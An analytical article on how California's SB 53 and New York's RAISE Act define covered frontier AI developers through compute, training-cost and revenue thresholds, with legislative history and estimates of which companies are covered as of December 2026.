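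New York will have more information because its disclosure statement goes to the Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the statement includes ownership details for privately or closely held companies, which can help the department trace affiliates. Large frontier developers share the department's costs, so they also have a small financial reason to notice when a competitor hasn't filed. Still, a company that believes it is below the threshold doesn't have to file, so the department won't automatically learn of borderline cases.

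### How the threshold reached $500 million

SB 53 originally had no revenue test. In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill to require safety disclosures from anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the bill as applying only to "a small number of well-resourced companies." The bill relied on the high cost of training to keep smaller companies out.

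The bill then went to the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis for the July 16 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described an amendment Wiener had accepted, which would cover a developer only if it also had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The stated aim was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups." The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. The amendments also deleted a proposed finding that the compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers.

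The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which supported adding a second test but not this particular one.

The July amendment counted only the developer's own revenue, so a lab with no sales would have fallen below the threshold even if it had a rich parent company. Amendments on September 5 added affiliates' revenue, raised the threshold to $500 million and created the lower tier. The table shows how the changes would have affected three labs without affiliates that had each trained a frontier model.

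| Version of SB 53 | Lab with $40 million in revenue | Lab with $300 million | Lab with $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8: compute only | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| July 16: $100 million test | No duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| September 5: $500 million test | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties |

The September amendments therefore gave the $300 million lab much lighter obligations but brought the $40 million lab back under the law. They also lightened the full duties, partly by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

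It is unclear who asked for the $500 million line. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on September 11, lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns," without naming anyone who requested it. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

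Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had also taken part. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. When the newspaper asked who had been involved in particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

The main business opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, publicly raised a different complaint. In a joint letter on the September version, they argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size." They wanted the law to apply wherever dangerous capabilities appeared, including at small companies. Raising the revenue threshold did not address that objection, and all three groups continued to oppose the bill unless it changed further.

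Supporters defended the distinction between large and small developers. Anthropic wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens." At the September hearing, Wiener said he did not want to give start-ups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI, because start-ups had fewer resources.

Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked about malicious developers with less than $500 million in revenue, who she feared would be "under the radar." Wiener replied that smaller developers would still have some duties, and that few labs could afford to train a model above the compute threshold. He conceded that someone could always ignore the law. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

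### What a revenue test measures

The best argument for a revenue test is that revenue tracks a developer's ability to pay for compliance. Suppose that writing a framework, carrying out the assessments it requires and updating it costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 5% for one earning $40 million. The smaller company might have to take the money from research or product development, and might not have a legal or safety team to do the work.

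Companies already calculate revenue for their accounts and taxes, whereas a compute estimate can depend on uncertain assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider how simple the definitions are to apply, how early a developer can know its status, and whether outsiders can verify it. The revenue test does well on the first two, but outsiders can verify revenue much more easily for listed companies than for private ones.

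The compute test is mainly what spares academic researchers, although this is also offered as an argument for the revenue test. A large university can have well over $500 million in revenue from tuition, hospitals and research contracts. If it trained a frontier model, it could be a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, which, unlike New York's act, has no academic exemption. In practice, universities lack the computing power. A witness at the September hearing said Stanford had only 300 of the specialized chips used to develop large models. At 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilization, those chips would need about 26 years to reach 10^26 operations.

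The chief objection is that revenue doesn't measure what a model can do or what its developer spends. The business groups quoted a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that company-level thresholds "may inadvertently ignore key players," since small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. Their example was DeepSeek. California's legislators accepted part of this point, writing in SB 53's preamble that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

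Bommasani and colleagues also warned that such thresholds could cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by applying the compute test first. A bank that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is doing much more than experimenting, and it can afford to write a framework.

Revenue is an imperfect measure even of what a developer can afford. A lab with $5 billion from investors and no sales can hire more safety staff than a company that earns $600 million and spends nearly all of it running its service, yet only the second must publish a framework. The test works best for established companies, whose sales fund most of their work, and worst for young labs that rely on investors' money.

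## New York's training-cost test and its replacement

New York's first coverage test was based on a developer's spending on computing power rather than its revenue, so it would have covered well-funded young labs with few sales. The legislature passed this test in June 2025 and replaced it with California's in March 2026.

### The test as passed in June 2025

Both houses passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025). The text they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), recognized two kinds of frontier model:

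1. an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million; or
2. an AI model made by distilling a model that meets those two conditions, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

A distilled model did not have to pass 10^26 operations itself, because its teacher already had. Its compute cost included only its own training.

A company became a "large developer" once it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. Large developers had to write and publish a "safety and security protocol," similar to today's framework, before deploying a frontier model. They could not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The act placed no duties on other developers, so it had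 one tier, while the current law has two.

Summaries of the bill give the dollar figures differently, partly because $100 million appears in it twice, once as a condition on the model and once as a condition on the developer's total spending. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) gives the first, and PYMNTS, introducing an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, gives the second. The $5 million figure causes more confusion because legislators moved it. In an earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate, a developer had to have trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million to count as large. In the version that passed, the figure applies only to distilled models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) follows the final version.

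| Figure in the bill as passed | What it measured | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Compute cost of one model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Whether that model was a frontier model |
| More than $5 million | Compute cost of one model distilled from such a frontier model | Whether the distilled model was a frontier model too |
| More than $100 million in total | Compute costs of all the frontier models a developer had trained | Whether the developer was a large developer |

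Any developer that had trained an undistilled frontier model met the condition on total spending, since that model alone had cost more than $100 million. The total therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A company that distilled another lab's frontier model for $8 million had trained a frontier model, but it was not a large developer and had no duties under the act. It would have become one only after training 13 such models, for $104 million in all.

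The distillation rule had more effect on labs that were already large developers. If a lab distilled its own $150 million model into a smaller one for $8 million, the smaller model also counted as a frontier model, and the lab needed a protocol before releasing it.

The definition of distillation covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The student model had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student that learned only by reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its answers, probably fell outside the definition. A model distilled from another distilled model was also excluded, because the teacher itself had to have passed 10^26 operations.

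Accredited colleges and universities, wherever they were located, did not count as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer sold all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar test, covering models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to produce (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York kept both numbers and added the rules on distilled models and total spending. Critics of SB 1047 had warned that its thresholds could become obsolete, covering routine AI development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. New York's distillation rule partly addressed the concern about smaller models, but its cost condition was open to the same criticism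 as California's.

### Why a cost test is unstable

The cost of a training run depends on the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the price of using each chip for an hour:

Cost = C ÷ (S × 3,600) × R

C is the training compute, S is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and R is the hourly rental price of a chip.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, a training run of just over 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, and the model is a frontier model under New York's original test. At $1.40, the run costs about $97 million, and the model does not qualify. The run reaches the test's $100 million threshold at about $1.44 per chip-hour.

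The table applies the formula to several combinations of speed and price, chosen for illustration.

| Useful operations per second per chip | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^14 | $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^14 | $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| 10^15 | $3.00 | $83 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
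| 3 × 10^14 | $1.40 | $130 million | 7.7 × 10^25 |

When $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations, the cost condition is harder to meet than the compute condition, so it determines which models count as frontier models. This may already have been true when New York passed the bill. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, an undistilled model needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to count as a frontier model in New York.

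Better chips lower the cost of a training run even when they rent for more. The $3-an-hour chips in the example cost more than twice as much per hour as the $1.40 chips, but they finish so much sooner that the run is cheaper. Inefficiency raises the cost. A developer that pays $1.40 an hour and gets 30% utilization instead of 40% spends an extra $32 million on the same number of operations. Its model meets the cost test only because of the extra spending, even though it is no more capable than the more efficient developer's model.

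The act fixed the price at the start of training, so a developer could work out its status in advance and later price changes could not affect it. However, if the price fell from $2 to $1.40 over six months, two developers could train identical models and the act would apply only to the one that started before the fall. A developer just over the threshold might avoid the act by waiting a few months to start training.

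The act also left unclear which work to include in the cost. It counted compute for the "final training run," which excludes failed attempts and early experiments, but did not say whether that run included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spent $90 million on compute for pre-training and $20 million on compute for reinforcement learning. The compute cost is $110 million if both stages count, $90 million if only pre-training counts, and $20 million if "final" means the last stage. Only the first interpretation puts the model over $100 million. California's list of what counts toward the compute test, which New York later adopted, avoids most of this problem by naming the later stages.

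### Market prices and actual spending

The act valued compute at "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States," as the developer reasonably assessed them, rather than at what the developer had paid. The difference matters most for large technology companies that own their chips.

If the market price is $2 per chip-hour, a company that uses 69 million chip-hours on its own hardware has a compute cost of $139 million under the act. If the purchase price, electricity and upkeep come to $0.80 per chip-hour, it spends only about $56 million. A lab that rents at a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it also spends less than its compute cost. A start-up that rents at short notice might spend more. If it pays $2 an hour for the same number of chip-hours when the market average is $1.40, it spends $139 million, but its compute cost is only $97 million.

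Valuing compute at market prices treated companies that owned their chips the same as those that rented them. It prevented a company from lowering its compute cost through accounting choices, such as how quickly it writes off its hardware or how little its cloud division charges its AI lab. A company also could not escape the act just because it had cheap access to chips.

But chips that a company designs only for its own use have no published rental price, so the company would have to choose a comparable chip. Cloud companies also charge different prices for the same chip, depending on how long the customer commits to renting it. The act did not specify which of these prices to average, or whether large providers' prices should carry more weight. With prices near $1.44 an hour, one reasonable average could put a model over the cost threshold and another could put it under. The act did not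 require developers to publish their calculation.

Unlike revenue, the compute cost in New York's act was a hypothetical figure that a developer would have had to work out only for this law.

### How California's test replaced it

The legislature did not send the act to Governor Hochul until December 2025. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, with a revenue test that California's legislators had added after New York passed its bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11 that Hochul's proposal replaced the original text with language nearly identical to SB 53.

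City & State New York (2025) called the proposal a complete rewrite and reported that talks first reached a stalemate, with Hochul treating it as her best offer and legislators unable to accept so much weakening. Sources who spoke to the newsletter Transformer for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* objected in particular to the loss of the distillation rule, and one said, "They just let China off the hook." Legislators had included the rule to reach companies such as DeepSeek.

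That criticism overstates what the original rule would have done. Even if DeepSeek-V3's teacher had been a frontier model under the act, V3's training budget of about $6 million would have been only about 6% of the total spending needed to make DeepSeek a large developer. The rule would not have covered a company just for producing one capable model cheaply, though it could have covered one that spent heavily on distillation.

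Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, after legislative leaders had won some changes to her proposal. Her approval depended on the legislature passing the agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk. So for a few months, the enacted and agreed texts had different tests. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned on January 2 that the statute "as literally enacted" still used compute costs.

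The new version kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but dropped the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amendments as S8828 on January 8, 2026. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the entire original article, including its definition of compute cost, and replaces it with a new article that uses California's compute and revenue tests.

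The original act was to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it was signed, according to PYMNTS. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the Assembly passed the amendments on March 11, but that they did not reach Hochul until March 20, and she signed them on March 27. By these dates, New York's training-cost test was nominally in effect for eight days. The amendments moved the start of the whole act to January 1, 2027.

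Hochul objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to her approval message, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. She also said that building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states," according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules and give companies clearer expectations. Consistency between states was also politically useful, because a week before Hochul signed the act, President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

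These reasons are about clear duties and consistent laws, not the difficulty of measuring training cost. New York seems to have adopted the revenue test mainly because it came with the rest of California's text.

### Who left coverage and who entered

The table compares four hypothetical developers that have no affiliates and offer their models in New York. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and has a market price of $1 an hour, so 10^26 operations cost $69 million.

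| Developer | Original test | Current test |
|---|---|---|
| Established company: one model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations ($208 million); revenue of $50 billion | Large developer, full duties | Large frontier developer, full duties |
| Investor-funded lab: one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations ($139 million); revenue of $40 million | Large developer, full duties | Frontier developer, basic duties |
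| Software company: one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations ($83 million); revenue of $5 billion | No duties | Large frontier developer, full duties |
| Distiller: four models distilled from another company's frontier model, each with 4.3 × 10^25 operations ($30 million); revenue of $800 million | Large developer, full duties | No duties |

The established company passes either way. The investor-funded lab stays within the law but no longer has to publish a framework.

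The old test excluded the software company because its training cost too little, but the company is now covered, and its high sales put it in the upper tier. A start-up with the same model and $40 million in revenue would also be newly covered, but only in the lower tier. Any developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations now has at least some duties, even if the training cost less than $100 million. This expansion is easy to overlook because the amendments also weakened the duties and fines.

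The distiller is no longer covered, whatever its revenue, because none of its models has passed 10^26 operations and the current act has no separate rule for distilled models. Developers that distill their own models are still covered, as in California, because they trained the teacher model, but their distilled models below 10^26 operations no longer count as frontier models.

Several other changes affect coverage:

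- The original act applied to any AI model that met the numbers. The current one applies only to foundation models, so a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a system solely for weather forecasting would have no duties.
- A developer can now become a frontier developer when it begins training. Under the original act, it had to have trained a frontier model already.
- Total spending can only grow, so a developer that became large under the original act would have stayed large. Under the revenue test, its status can change every January.
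- The original act made the buyer of all rights in a frontier model responsible for it. The current definition depends on who trained the model, so a company that buys only the model, without buying the developer or training the model further, does not appear to be a frontier developer.

### What still differs between the states

New York now defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer the same way California does, but its act does not apply to exactly the same developers because it keeps the original bill's limit to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState suggests that this limit may help the act survive legal challenges. Companies often challenge state laws by arguing that the laws regulate business in other states, and New York could respond that its act requires a connection to the state.

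The limit will rarely exclude a publicly released model. A lab in San Francisco that sells access to customers in Manhattan has deployed its model partly in New York, and a developer that lets New Yorkers download a model's weights probably has too. The limit matters more for unreleased models. If the lab trains a model in Oregon and only its staff in California use it, New York's act does not apply to that model, although California's does.

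New York's exemption for academic research now covers only colleges and universities in the state, so a Massachusetts university that offers a frontier model to New Yorkers no longer qualifies. A separate exemption covers Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to New York research institutions. California has neither exemption.

New York's act also differs from California's in authorizing the office that runs it to adopt regulations. The office could use them to explain what counts as control of another company or how to treat fine-tuning by a second developer, questions that California has left to its legislature and courts.

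Illinois copied the aligned test in its own 2026 act but did not bring back New York's training-cost test or the rule on distilled models.

### Registering in New York by January 1, 2027

New York's Department of Financial Services handles large frontier developers' disclosure statements through its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. DIGIT opened the registration portal on November 10 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), and developers have until January 1, 2027 to register.

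A company has to register only if it meets both the compute and revenue tests, has a frontier model with a connection to New York, and is not exempt. It files the statement through DIGIT's portal and pays its share of the office's costs when the department assesses it. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) makes the duty look broader than it is by describing large frontier developers simply as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include most large retailers and banks.

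The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, which ends on December 31, 2026, one day before the deadline. A company with revenue close to $500 million therefore has to rely on an estimate.

The statement must identify the developer's owners, as well as its business names, offices and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. For publicly traded companies, it must list only owners of 50% or more. A private lab with many investors therefore has much more to disclose than a subsidiary of a listed company.

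The act does not list training compute or revenue among the required items, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office," so DIGIT could ask for both. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the information changes materially.

DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information, after giving notice and holding a hearing. A company that registered 90 days late could owe $90,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general's fines of up to $1 million may also apply, because they cover failure to "transmit a compliant document" required by the act, and a disclosure statement seems to be one. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a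 new unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring.

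## Which companies are covered today

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are almost certainly large frontier developers, which must publish a framework. Meta probably is too. Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance easily exceed the revenue threshold, but public information doesn't show whether any of them has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most smaller labs are below the revenue threshold, the compute threshold or both.

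This list is an estimate because SB 53 does not create a public register of covered developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

### How far the evidence goes

A company's status depends on its 2025 revenue through December 31, 2026, and on its 2026 revenue starting January 1, 2027. The compute test has no time limit, so a company that trained a frontier model in 2025 is still a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller.

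Most of the compute estimates below come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of AI models. If a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch calculates a model's compute much as the developer would. Otherwise, it may have to infer the figure from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30.

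Because these margins are wide, an estimate must be well above the legal threshold of 10^26 before its whole range exceeds that figure. A Confident estimate must be above 3 × 10^26, a Likely one above 10^27 and a Speculative one above 3 × 10^27. A Speculative estimate of 2 × 10^26 is therefore weak evidence that a model crosses the threshold, and settling the question requires other evidence.

Revenue is easier to assess, because rough figures are enough for a company far above the $500 million threshold. Epoch AI collects such figures from company statements and press reports, but warns that no single figure is completely reliable.

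| Company | Best compute evidence | Best evidence on 2025 revenue | Must it publish a framework? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside analysts put at least one 2025 model above 10^26 | At least $5 billion | Yes | Nearly certain |
| Anthropic | Rough estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for a 2025 model; very large compute spending since | At least $1 billion | Yes | Nearly certain |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Billions, with affiliates | Yes | Nearly certain |
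| Google | No published total; among the largest users of AI compute | Over $100 billion | Yes | Very likely |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 in 2024; later models unclear | Over $100 billion | Probably | Likely, by inference |
| Microsoft | A 2025 model trained on about 15,000 chips | Over $100 billion | Unclear | Depends on compute |
| Amazon | No published total | Over $100 billion | Unclear | Depends on compute |
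| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 for a 2024 model | Over $100 billion | Probably not | Low confidence |
| Apple | No published total; new models build on Google's | Over $100 billion | Probably not | Depends on how the law treats fine-tuning |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | No published totals | Little or none | No | High confidence; the lower tier is possible |
| Mistral | A 2025 model trained on 3,000 chips | Below about $400 million | No | High confidence |
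| Cohere | A 2025 model with 111 billion parameters | Below about $240 million | No | High confidence |
| Alibaba | No published total for its largest models | Over $100 billion | Unclear | Depends on compute |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro, about 2.5 × 10^25 | Over $100 billion | Unclear | Depends on compute |
| DeepSeek | About 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 | Below $1 billion, before affiliates | Probably not | Fairly high for its 2025 models |
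| Moonshot | About 6 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 | Below $1 billion | Probably not | Fairly high for models up to early 2026 |
| Zhipu | About 7 × 10^24 for GLM-5 | Below $1 billion | Probably not | Fairly high for models up to early 2026 |

### The four clearest cases

The compute evidence is strongest for **xAI**. Its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's database with estimated training compute above 10^26. Epoch AI puts the figure for its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of the field. Grok 4 would still be above the threshold if the true figure were a third of that estimate.

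xAI might have failed the revenue test on its own. A chart published by the data-visualization site Voronoi, based on Epoch's figures, shows xAI reaching $500 million in annualized revenue during 2025. Its calendar-year total was probably lower, because the company was growing. xAI still passes the test because its affiliates' revenue counts too, and SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet. SpaceX did not acquire xAI until February 2, 2026 (PitchBook, 2026), but the two companies were already affiliates because Elon Musk controlled both.

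**OpenAI** passes the revenue test many times over. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion in August. Even without that growth, it would have taken in about $5 billion in 2025.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts placed only a few models above the compute threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Transformer reported that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the earlier trend would have taken it to about 10^27 operations. This doesn't affect OpenAI's status, because one frontier model is enough to meet the compute threshold. It could affect which releases need a transparency report, since that duty applies to each model separately. A model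 with a smaller pre-training run may still pass the threshold once the developer adds reinforcement learning.

**Anthropic** may have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations with Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, but the available estimate is too uncertain to tell. Epoch AI puts the model at 1.5 × 10^26 operations and labels the figure Speculative. The true number could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27.

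Anthropic's resources are much better evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about 0.7% of that, based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million. Epoch AI also reports that Amazon built Anthropic a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilization, that many chips would reach 10^26 operations in just over four days. With this much hardware, Anthropic could stay below the threshold only by choosing to train unusually small models, and its conduct, described below, suggests that it hasn't done so.

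Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $5 billion by July, so Anthropic took in at least $1 billion over the year.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. According to Epoch AI, when customers buy access through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price. The difference does not matter here because both companies are far above the $500 million threshold. Voronoi put annualized revenue in early 2026 at about $24 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, so both will still be above the threshold when the test switches to 2026 revenue on January 1.

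**Google** has not published a training total that shows whether it meets the compute threshold, so this has to be inferred. It designs its own AI chips, runs some of the world's largest data centers, and trains its Gemini models to compete with those of the other three companies. Epoch AI includes Google DeepMind among the five leading developers whose compute use it tracks. Google is very unlikely to have kept pace with less compute than xAI used in early 2025. Its parent company, Alphabet, has enough revenue to meet the revenue threshold.

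### Large companies with unclear training totals

The revenue test has no practical effect on Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or Apple. Each exceeds $500 million in revenue within about two days.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most of them could certainly afford to develop a frontier model. But cloud companies rent many of their chips to customers and use others to answer queries. Oracle, for instance, is in this group mainly because it rents out computing power. Owning chips or selling access to another company's model does not make a company a frontier developer.

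Meta is the most likely of the five to be covered. It reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, Meta would have reached the threshold about seven months after Llama 3.1. Meta may not have followed the industry trend, but it has since built a new AI division and far larger data centers.

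Microsoft's status is less clear. Investing in OpenAI and selling its models don't count as training them, but Microsoft also trains its own models. It said it used about 15,000 H100 chips for MAI-1-preview, which it announced in August 2025. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about 193 days to perform 10^26 operations, which is longer than most training runs. That model was probably below the threshold, but a later one trained on a larger cluster could easily exceed it.

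Even less evidence is available for Amazon, whose own models are called Nova. The New Carlisle data center is better evidence about Anthropic than about Amazon, because the relevant fact is who trains the models there.

Nvidia publishes unusually full details of its models. Its Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia could train a much larger model whenever it chose to, so the conclusion that it isn't covered is less certain than it looks from this figure alone.

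Apple could become a test case for the unsettled rule on fine-tuning. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini. If Google trained the underlying model with more than 10^26 operations and Apple then modified it, counting both companies' training would make Apple a large frontier developer. If each company counts only its own training, Apple is probably outside the law. The second reading seems better, for the reasons given earlier, but Apple has more at stake than the small companies usually discussed in this debate.

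### Well-funded start-ups, Mistral and Cohere

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have each raised at least $2 billion from investors, but none of them could have earned $500 million in 2025. Safe Superintelligence planned to build no product before superintelligence. Thinking Machines released its first product, a tool for fine-tuning models, in October 2025, and Reflection AI was still preparing its first large open-weight model that year. No larger company is known to control any of the three.

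They don't have to publish a framework in 2026, but any of them could be a frontier developer in the lower tier. A run costing $70 million would use 3.5% of a $2 billion investment. If one of these labs has started such a run, it must already report critical safety incidents to California, even if it has never released a model.

Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, fall short of the revenue threshold. The technology research site AIMultiple lists annual revenue of about $400 million for Mistral and $240 million for Cohere, alongside 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. AIMultiple is a weak source, but Epoch AI also found that every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025. Calendar-year revenue would have been lower than the run rate for companies that were growing.

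Both also appear to fall below the compute threshold. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Cohere's Command A has 111 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, several times as many as developers of comparable models reported using. Even if Mistral's revenue passes $500 million in 2026, the company will have no duties next year unless it has also trained a much larger model.

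### Chinese developers

Chinese labs often publish the weights of their models along with the numbers needed to estimate compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This is about 1/34 of the threshold. Even mistakenly counting all 1 trillion parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25, just under it.

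Moonshot built Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. The two stages together took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-seventeenth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to this, but it would have to use 16 times as much compute as all the pre-training to reach the threshold.

These results don't extend to every later Moonshot model. A new model with 32 billion active parameters would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, which is implausible, but one with 300 billion would need only about 56 trillion.

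The same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Singer and Phillips-Robins likewise concluded in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, released in February 2026. That comes to about 6.8 × 10^24.

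DeepSeek's revenue is uncertain. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count toward the $500 million. DeepSeek could therefore go directly from no duties to full duties with its first frontier model, as a subsidiary of a large company would.

Alibaba and ByteDance are the two Chinese companies most likely to be large frontier developers now. Both already meet the revenue threshold. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance trained Doubao-pro with about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the compute threshold. If ByteDance has since increased its training compute at even half the usual yearly multiple, it has passed 10^26. Alibaba's position is similar, but as Curl pointed out, outsiders don't have compute figures for its Qwen models.

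### Five to eight companies, and no models?

The most common estimate is that the law covers five to eight companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* gives this estimate and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The public evidence supports the lower end of the range. It points to four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and probably a fifth, Meta. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would bring the total to seven, and adding Alibaba and ByteDance would make nine. The true number could be slightly above eight, especially if regulators count foreign companies, but nothing suggests that dozens are covered. The identity of the companies is less certain than their number. Brookings lists Microsoft, for which the compute evidence is thin, and omits xAI, for which it is strongest.

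The estimate also leaves out the lower tier, so the total number of frontier developers could be higher.

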